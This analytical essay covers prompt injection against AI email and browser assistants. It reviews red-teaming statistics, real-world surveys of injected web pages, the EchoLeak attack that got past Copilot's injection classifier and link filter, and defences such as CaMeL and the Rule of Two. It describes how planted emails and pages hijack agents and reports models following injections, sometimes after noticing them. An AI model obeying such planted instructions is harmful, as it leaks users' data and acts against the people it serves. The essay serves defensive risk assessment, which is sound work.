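They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an early Meta model, with behaviours such as being disagreeable. They couldn't extract a bad generator from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted.

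The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the model is a mixture of a better and a worse part. Any model can be divided this way, but the theorem requires a division that holds for texts of every length, with the worse part, P₋, behaving badly after any prompt. The model must then give every bad text, however long, at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. If a model is just as unlikely to write a bad sentence after a hundred bad sentences as after none, its probability of writing the whole text shrinks with each sentence, so no fixed α above zero meets this requirement. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming that enough bad text will make the model behave badly. Llama 2 did behave this way, but whether a model trained to ignore instructions in emails would do the same is an empirical question.

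The basic theorem also assumes that the attacker writes the whole prompt, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker writes only part of it, such as a planted email, and the operator and user write the rest. Wolf and colleagues extend the proof to models with a fixed opening instruction. Under further assumptions, the prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. But the proof covers only the next sentence the model writes, and an email assistant without permission to forward documents can't forward one, whatever the model writes.

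The theorem is thus a reason to expect that a successful prompt exists when a model's safety depends on training alone, but it does not estimate how much work an attacker would need to find one.

### How much a clean result should change beliefs

These arguments may give failed attacks too little weight. If many skilled people attack a system in many different ways for a long time and nobody breaks it, that is evidence that it is hard to break. Cryptographers trust standard ciphers largely for this reason.

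The objection is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. Let d be the probability that the testers would find a weakness of a certain kind if the system had one. After a clean result,

odds of a weakness = earlier odds × (1 − d).

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its email assistant has a particular prompt injection weakness. If testing had a 90% chance of detecting the weakness if present, finding nothing lowers the company's estimate to about 9%. With a 30% chance of detection, the estimate falls only to about 41%. If the testers could not have found the weakness, the estimate stays at 50%, however many attempts they made.

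A company can estimate d from how often the same testers find weaknesses that others have found. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios that human competitors had broken. If d is 69%, a search that finds nothing would lower a 50% chance of a weakness to 24%. Repeating the same search would probably lower it only a little more, because the second run would tend to miss the same weaknesses. A team that works differently would help more. If it could find 60% of the weaknesses that the search misses, and it found none, the chance would fall from 24% to 11%.

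The choice of search can greatly affect how many scenarios testers break. He and colleagues ran two searches on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, without adding their own defence. With about 250 attempts per scenario, one search broke 20 of the 40 scenarios and the other broke 37. A company that used only the first would have missed at least 17 scenarios that the second could break.

The answer also depends on what the company believed beforehand. Since contestants broke all 13 models in the public competition, a company might start out 99% sure that some attack works on its assistant. After a clean result with d at 90%, it should still be 91% sure. The same result could change its estimate much more on a narrower question, such as whether an attacker with the testers' skills could break the assistant within a week.

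Anthropic's browser test could clearly expose weaknesses in models. Without safeguards, its attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. There is less evidence that the test could expose a weakness in auto mode. Across all models and settings, only two of about 9,000 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, both against Opus 4.8. Auto mode may be very hard to get past, or the red-teamers may not have had enough opportunity to develop attacks against it.

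Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly. The company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card. If skilled people spent several weeks trying to get past auto mode and failed, that would be considerably stronger evidence than another 129 scenarios in which the same kinds of attack failed.

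## From success rate to residual risk

A company can't estimate how much harm to expect from an attack success rate alone, even an accurate one. The rate measures only how often attacks succeed once they reach the system. The harm also depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each successful one does, and red-teaming gives little information about either.

### Expected harm as a product of four factors

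Over any period,

expected harm = items read × share carrying an attack × chance of success × harm per success.

For an email assistant, the items are emails, which the company can count. The share that carries an attack depends on what criminals choose to do. Red-teaming estimates the chance that an attack succeeds, and it helps estimate the harm by showing what a hijacked assistant can do. For example, testers can establish that the assistant will forward a private document to a stranger, but not what the document is worth or whether its owner will notice in time to limit the damage.

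Suppose the assistant reads a million emails a day across all its users, one in 100,000 carries an attack, and 0.2% of attacks succeed. Ten hostile emails then arrive each day, and about seven attacks succeed each year. If criminals send a hundred times as many, about 730 succeed each year, although the assistant and its test results haven't changed. Even if the company also cut the success rate to 0.02%, about 73 attacks would succeed each year, compared with seven originally.

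The risk to an individual user looks less alarming. If each user receives 50 emails a day, the million emails go to 20,000 people, and each person has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of suffering a successful attack within a year. With a hundred times as many attacks, that chance is about 1 in 27.

An error in any of the factors changes the result in proportion. If a company knows the attack success rate to within a factor of two, but the share of hostile emails only to within a factor of a hundred, more red-teaming will hardly improve its estimate. Even if a test of 129 scenarios produces no successful attack, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%, and the assistant in the example could still suffer up to 84 successful attacks a year.

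### Why averages mislead

The 0.2% in the example is an average over the attacks that testers happened to try. Criminals don't pick from that collection at random. If attack 1 arrives n₁ times, succeeds with probability s₁ and causes harm h₁ when it does, and so on for the others, then

expected harm = n₁s₁h₁ + n₂s₂h₂ + n₃s₃h₃ + …

Multiplying the averages gives the same answer only if the most common attacks are no more successful or harmful than the rest, but criminals have every reason to prefer attacks that work.

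Suppose testers try 250 attacks, of which one succeeds half the time and the other 249 never do. The average success rate is 0.2%. A criminal who discovers the attack that works will send only that one. Ten hostile emails a day will produce five successes, or more than 1,800 a year.

Dziemian and colleagues' reruns on the Claude and GPT models suggest that a success rate of one half is realistic for an attack that has already worked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. It looked like an ordinary message from a colleague about staff restructuring. The user in the test had asked for research into the day's emails about a new-employee process. That request suited the attack well, so other requests may have been safer.

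A planted email reaches one mailbox, but a web page can reach every user whose assistant opens it. If 100,000 assistants read a page carrying an attack with a 0.2% chance of success, about 200 will follow the attacker's instructions. If the attack works half the time, 50,000 will, perhaps all on the same day. An expected value doesn't show this clustering. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 7,300 mailboxes at once gives the same expected number of successes as losing about seven a year, one at a time. But a company that loses mailboxes one at a time can investigate each loss and fix the cause before the next, which it can't do if it loses thousands in a day.

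Attackers can also choose their victims. Suppose a successful attack would cost 1% of users $1 million each and everyone else $1,000. The average harm per success is about $11,000 if the attacker picks users at random, but $1 million if the attacker targets only that 1%.

### Attacks on public web pages

Web pages are the easiest place to look for real attacks. In a study published in 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for popular injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Many of the early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

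Most of the genuine injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the files on the user's machine. Google considered these crude and thought most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

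The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but if growth continued at that pace, malicious pages would triple every year and increase a hundredfold in about four years. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to automate their work.

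Google didn't publish an estimate of how common injections are, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) did, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. That happens to be close to the share of hostile emails in the example, but few of these injections would harm a user. Of the 15,387 injections collected from Common Crawl and two other sources, more than half were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. Thousands more asserted privacy or copyright, or were meant to expose bots. Only 13 injections, on ten pages, were meant to steal data.

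Even if all ten of those pages came from the 1.2 billion, they would make up one page in 120 million. An assistant that read a million random pages a day would come across about three of them a year. If each had a 0.2% chance of success, one would succeed roughly every 160 years. A company that instead used the share of pages containing any injection would predict about six successes a year, so the result depends heavily on which injections count as attacks.

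The true share is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses attacks that use other wording or another language. A site can also show an injection to AI agents but hide it from the archive's crawler. Both studies largely left out pages that require a login, including most social media, and neither covered private email. Agents also don't visit pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, although rates were elevated for job listings and shopping, even on some well-known sites.

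To test how often these real injections work, they also gave 100 of them to 13 models whose task was to summarise the page. Closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received the HTML, which can reveal that a passage is invisible to readers. The difference was partly because the HTML was sometimes too long for the model to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Since the models had no tools and many of the injections were instructions to do something harmless, these rates may not apply to an attempt to steal data.

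A company can also look for attacks in its own traffic. David C recommends recording what the model reads and writes and which tools it uses, because attackers will probably need several tries and their failures may show up in the logs. The number of attacks detected this way is only a lower limit on the number attempted. If a detector blocks 90% of planted emails, the count leaves out the 10% it misses, which are the ones that can still do harm.

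### Flaws in products already in use

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. A single crafted email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a filter on links.

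Microsoft had therefore foreseen this type of attack and built defences against it, but it is unclear how it had tested them. Testing each protection separately might not have been enough, because the attack had to get past all of them with one email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that he had seen related attacks in a dozen products, so the general method was already known.

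The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In the formula, the chance of success and the possible harm were high, while the number of attacks was apparently zero. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, about five months after the report. If a criminal had found the flaw in January, the number of victims would have depended on how fast Microsoft noticed and fixed it. A success rate measured before release doesn't include that response time.

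More is publicly known about the testing of OpenAI's Atlas browser agent. OpenAI had used human red-teamers and several layers of safeguards, and it received reports from outsiders. After the release, its automated attacker found a new class of successful attacks, with strategies that had not appeared in the human red-teaming or the outside reports. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a retrained model and stronger safeguards. The discovery shows that the human testing had missed something. It doesn't show that criminals would soon have found the same attacks, because OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's private reasoning and criminals can't.

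### What Google's risk framework measures

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, from January 2025, covers less than its title suggests. It describes a way to measure the chance that one type of attack succeeds, the planted email that asks for a private number. Automated attackers first optimise the email, and Google then calculates how often it works across a varied set of invented conversations.

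Two of the three automated attackers receive the probability that their latest attempt will succeed and use it to improve the next one, although outsiders rarely have access to such a figure. The third receives only the agent's replies. The result is a strong attacker's success rate in a single kind of scenario. It doesn't measure how often such emails arrive, how much a stolen passport number harms its owner, or other harms, such as deleted files.

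Google presents the framework as a way to track security improvements, and it works well for that. If everything else stays the same, halving the attack success rate halves the expected harm. But a product may still become riskier as the attack success rate falls if it gains users, tools and attackers.

Google has since described tests that are closer to its actual products. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains how the company simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications, with and without a given defence. The attacks are variations on weaknesses found by Google's red teams and by outside researchers it rewards, or described in public reports. These tests can show how much a defence helps in the whole system, at least against variations on known attacks. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate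 of attacks against Gemini but gives no figure.

### Narrow permissions

Some measures limit the harm even if every attack succeeds. David C advises companies to assume that the attacker has direct access to all the tools the model can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

OpenAI's guidance from March 2026 compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer accepts that some customers will lie to the worker, but limits how much the worker can refund. Suppose an AI agent can refund at most $50 per order and $2,000 a day. An attacker who fools it every time can't take more than $2,000 a day, so the company can calculate its maximum daily loss from refunds without knowing the attackers' success rate.

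This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit and if refunds are the only way the agent can cause a loss. An agent that can also read customers' addresses could leak them without issuing a refund. The limit also makes honest customers wait for a person if they are owed more than $50.

Login credentials are usually too broad to limit what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there. For instance, a person's email password lets an assistant read, send and delete any message, when the task may only require reading today's.

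OpenAI has added a check to ChatGPT called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. OpenAI says the model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, so the check matters only for the rest. It protects against leaks, but not against harms that require no data transfer, such as a misleading summary.

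### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit on combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should do no more than two of the following:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

If the task requires all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company needs some other reliable check.

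An ordinary email assistant does all three, since it reads strangers' messages, has access to the inbox and can send replies. Meta suggests three ways to stop an attacker from using it to steal private mail. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft. Each makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that ignores strangers will miss new customers, and one without access to private mail can hardly manage an inbox. If it often asks for approval, it saves less time. Meta acknowledges that users may also confirm a warning without reading it.

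The rule also assumes that the company can tell which inputs are trustworthy. A criminal who has taken over the email account of a user's friend would pass as a trusted sender. If the assistant saved a planted instruction to its notes, the instruction could appear trustworthy in a later session unless the company kept track of where the note came from.

Meta intends the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and doesn't claim that it prevents lesser ones such as false information in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to suit some useful agents badly, such as those that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose.

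### CaMeL

An assistant can be useful with both untrusted messages and private data if the messages don't control its actions. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces this with two language models and ordinary software. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in two and a half years.

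*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the steps. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. If the program needs information from an email, a quarantined model extracts it. The quarantined model has no tools and can't give instructions to the privileged model. The interpreter labels each extracted value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against fixed policies before it calls a tool.

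Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in the latest email, and an attacker wrote that email. The attacker can't add a step to the finished program, but he could still get the quarantined model to return his own address instead of the right one. But the label shows that the address came from an email, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

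*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states the main condition for this protection, which is that the quarantined model must have no control over the sequence of actions. This rules out tasks that depend on what an email asks for. Even when the condition holds, the data may still be at risk, and protecting it depends on policies that somebody has to write. If the policies are too loose, the report goes to the attacker, and if they are too strict, the user has to approve every message.

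The loss of usefulness seems moderate on tasks that suit the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was considerably more secure than Spotlighting and two other defences on the public test suite AgentDojo, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. It expects that loss to shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. However, AgentDojo's tasks may be easier to plan in advance than much real work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes another group of researchers as saying that designs like theirs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

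FIDES, a related design, keeps the two models apart but plans one step at a time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises both designs as rigid because they build the division between two models into the architecture. It also describes a small leak in CaMeL. If a program takes a step only when a secret condition is true, skipping the step can reveal that the condition is false, and CaMeL's labels don't record this. Each such leak reveals a single bit, and most systems of this kind tolerate it.

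Red-teaming is still useful for a system with fixed limits. Testers can check whether the interpreter blocks a forbidden message, which is much easier to establish than whether a model will resist every possible wording.

### Whether the problem can be solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both took a position on this residual risk in December 2025. David C, writing for the Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He tells companies to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove and to manage it through design and operation. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns that a wave of breaches may follow if companies put language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

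OpenAI, writing about Atlas two weeks later, agreed that a complete solution is unlikely and compared prompt injection to online scams. But it was more optimistic about managing the risk, expecting its automated attacker and retrained models to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It wants users eventually to trust an agent as they would a careful colleague. For now, it advises them to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions.

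They disagree mostly about what to rely on. David C prioritizes fixed limits on the system's actions over attempts to make the model more resistant. OpenAI's post on Atlas focused on resistance, but by March 2026 the company was also recommending designs that contain the damage when an attack succeeds. CaMeL is compatible with both positions. Its quarantined model can still be manipulated by a planted instruction, but the surrounding software prevents some of the consequences.

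### How this differs from other security testing

Every security test has these limits. A team that tries to break into a bank's website doesn't learn how many criminals will try or how much they would steal, and its failure to get in doesn't prove that the site is safe. The formula for expected harm applies to SQL injection as well.

SQL injection and prompt injection differ in what a company can do once it has found a weakness. If testers find an SQL injection, the developers can replace the faulty database query with a parameterised one, look for the same mistake in the rest of the code, and confirm that they have removed the cause. The chance of success by that route is then practically zero, however many people try it. Training a model against a prompt injection usually leaves some chance of success, which is hard to measure, and the expected number of successful attacks grows with the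 number of attempts.

Companies also have much more experience with SQL injection than with prompt injection. SQL injection has existed for nearly 30 years, and David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that a decade of breaches led to better practice. Records from those years show what attackers do and what breaches cost. For prompt injection, a company has to estimate the same things from a few surveys of web pages and a short list of disclosed flaws.

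Tests of employees are a closer parallel. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people click. They can't train everyone to be right every time, so they also limit what one employee's account can do. OpenAI draws this comparison, but The Decoder calls it misleading, and it does fail in at least two ways. Employees differ, so an email that fools one may make another suspicious enough to warn the rest, whereas thousands of assistants may run on the same model and share its weaknesses. A criminal can also often open an account and practise on the same assistant his victim uses, while he has no copy of an employee to practise on.
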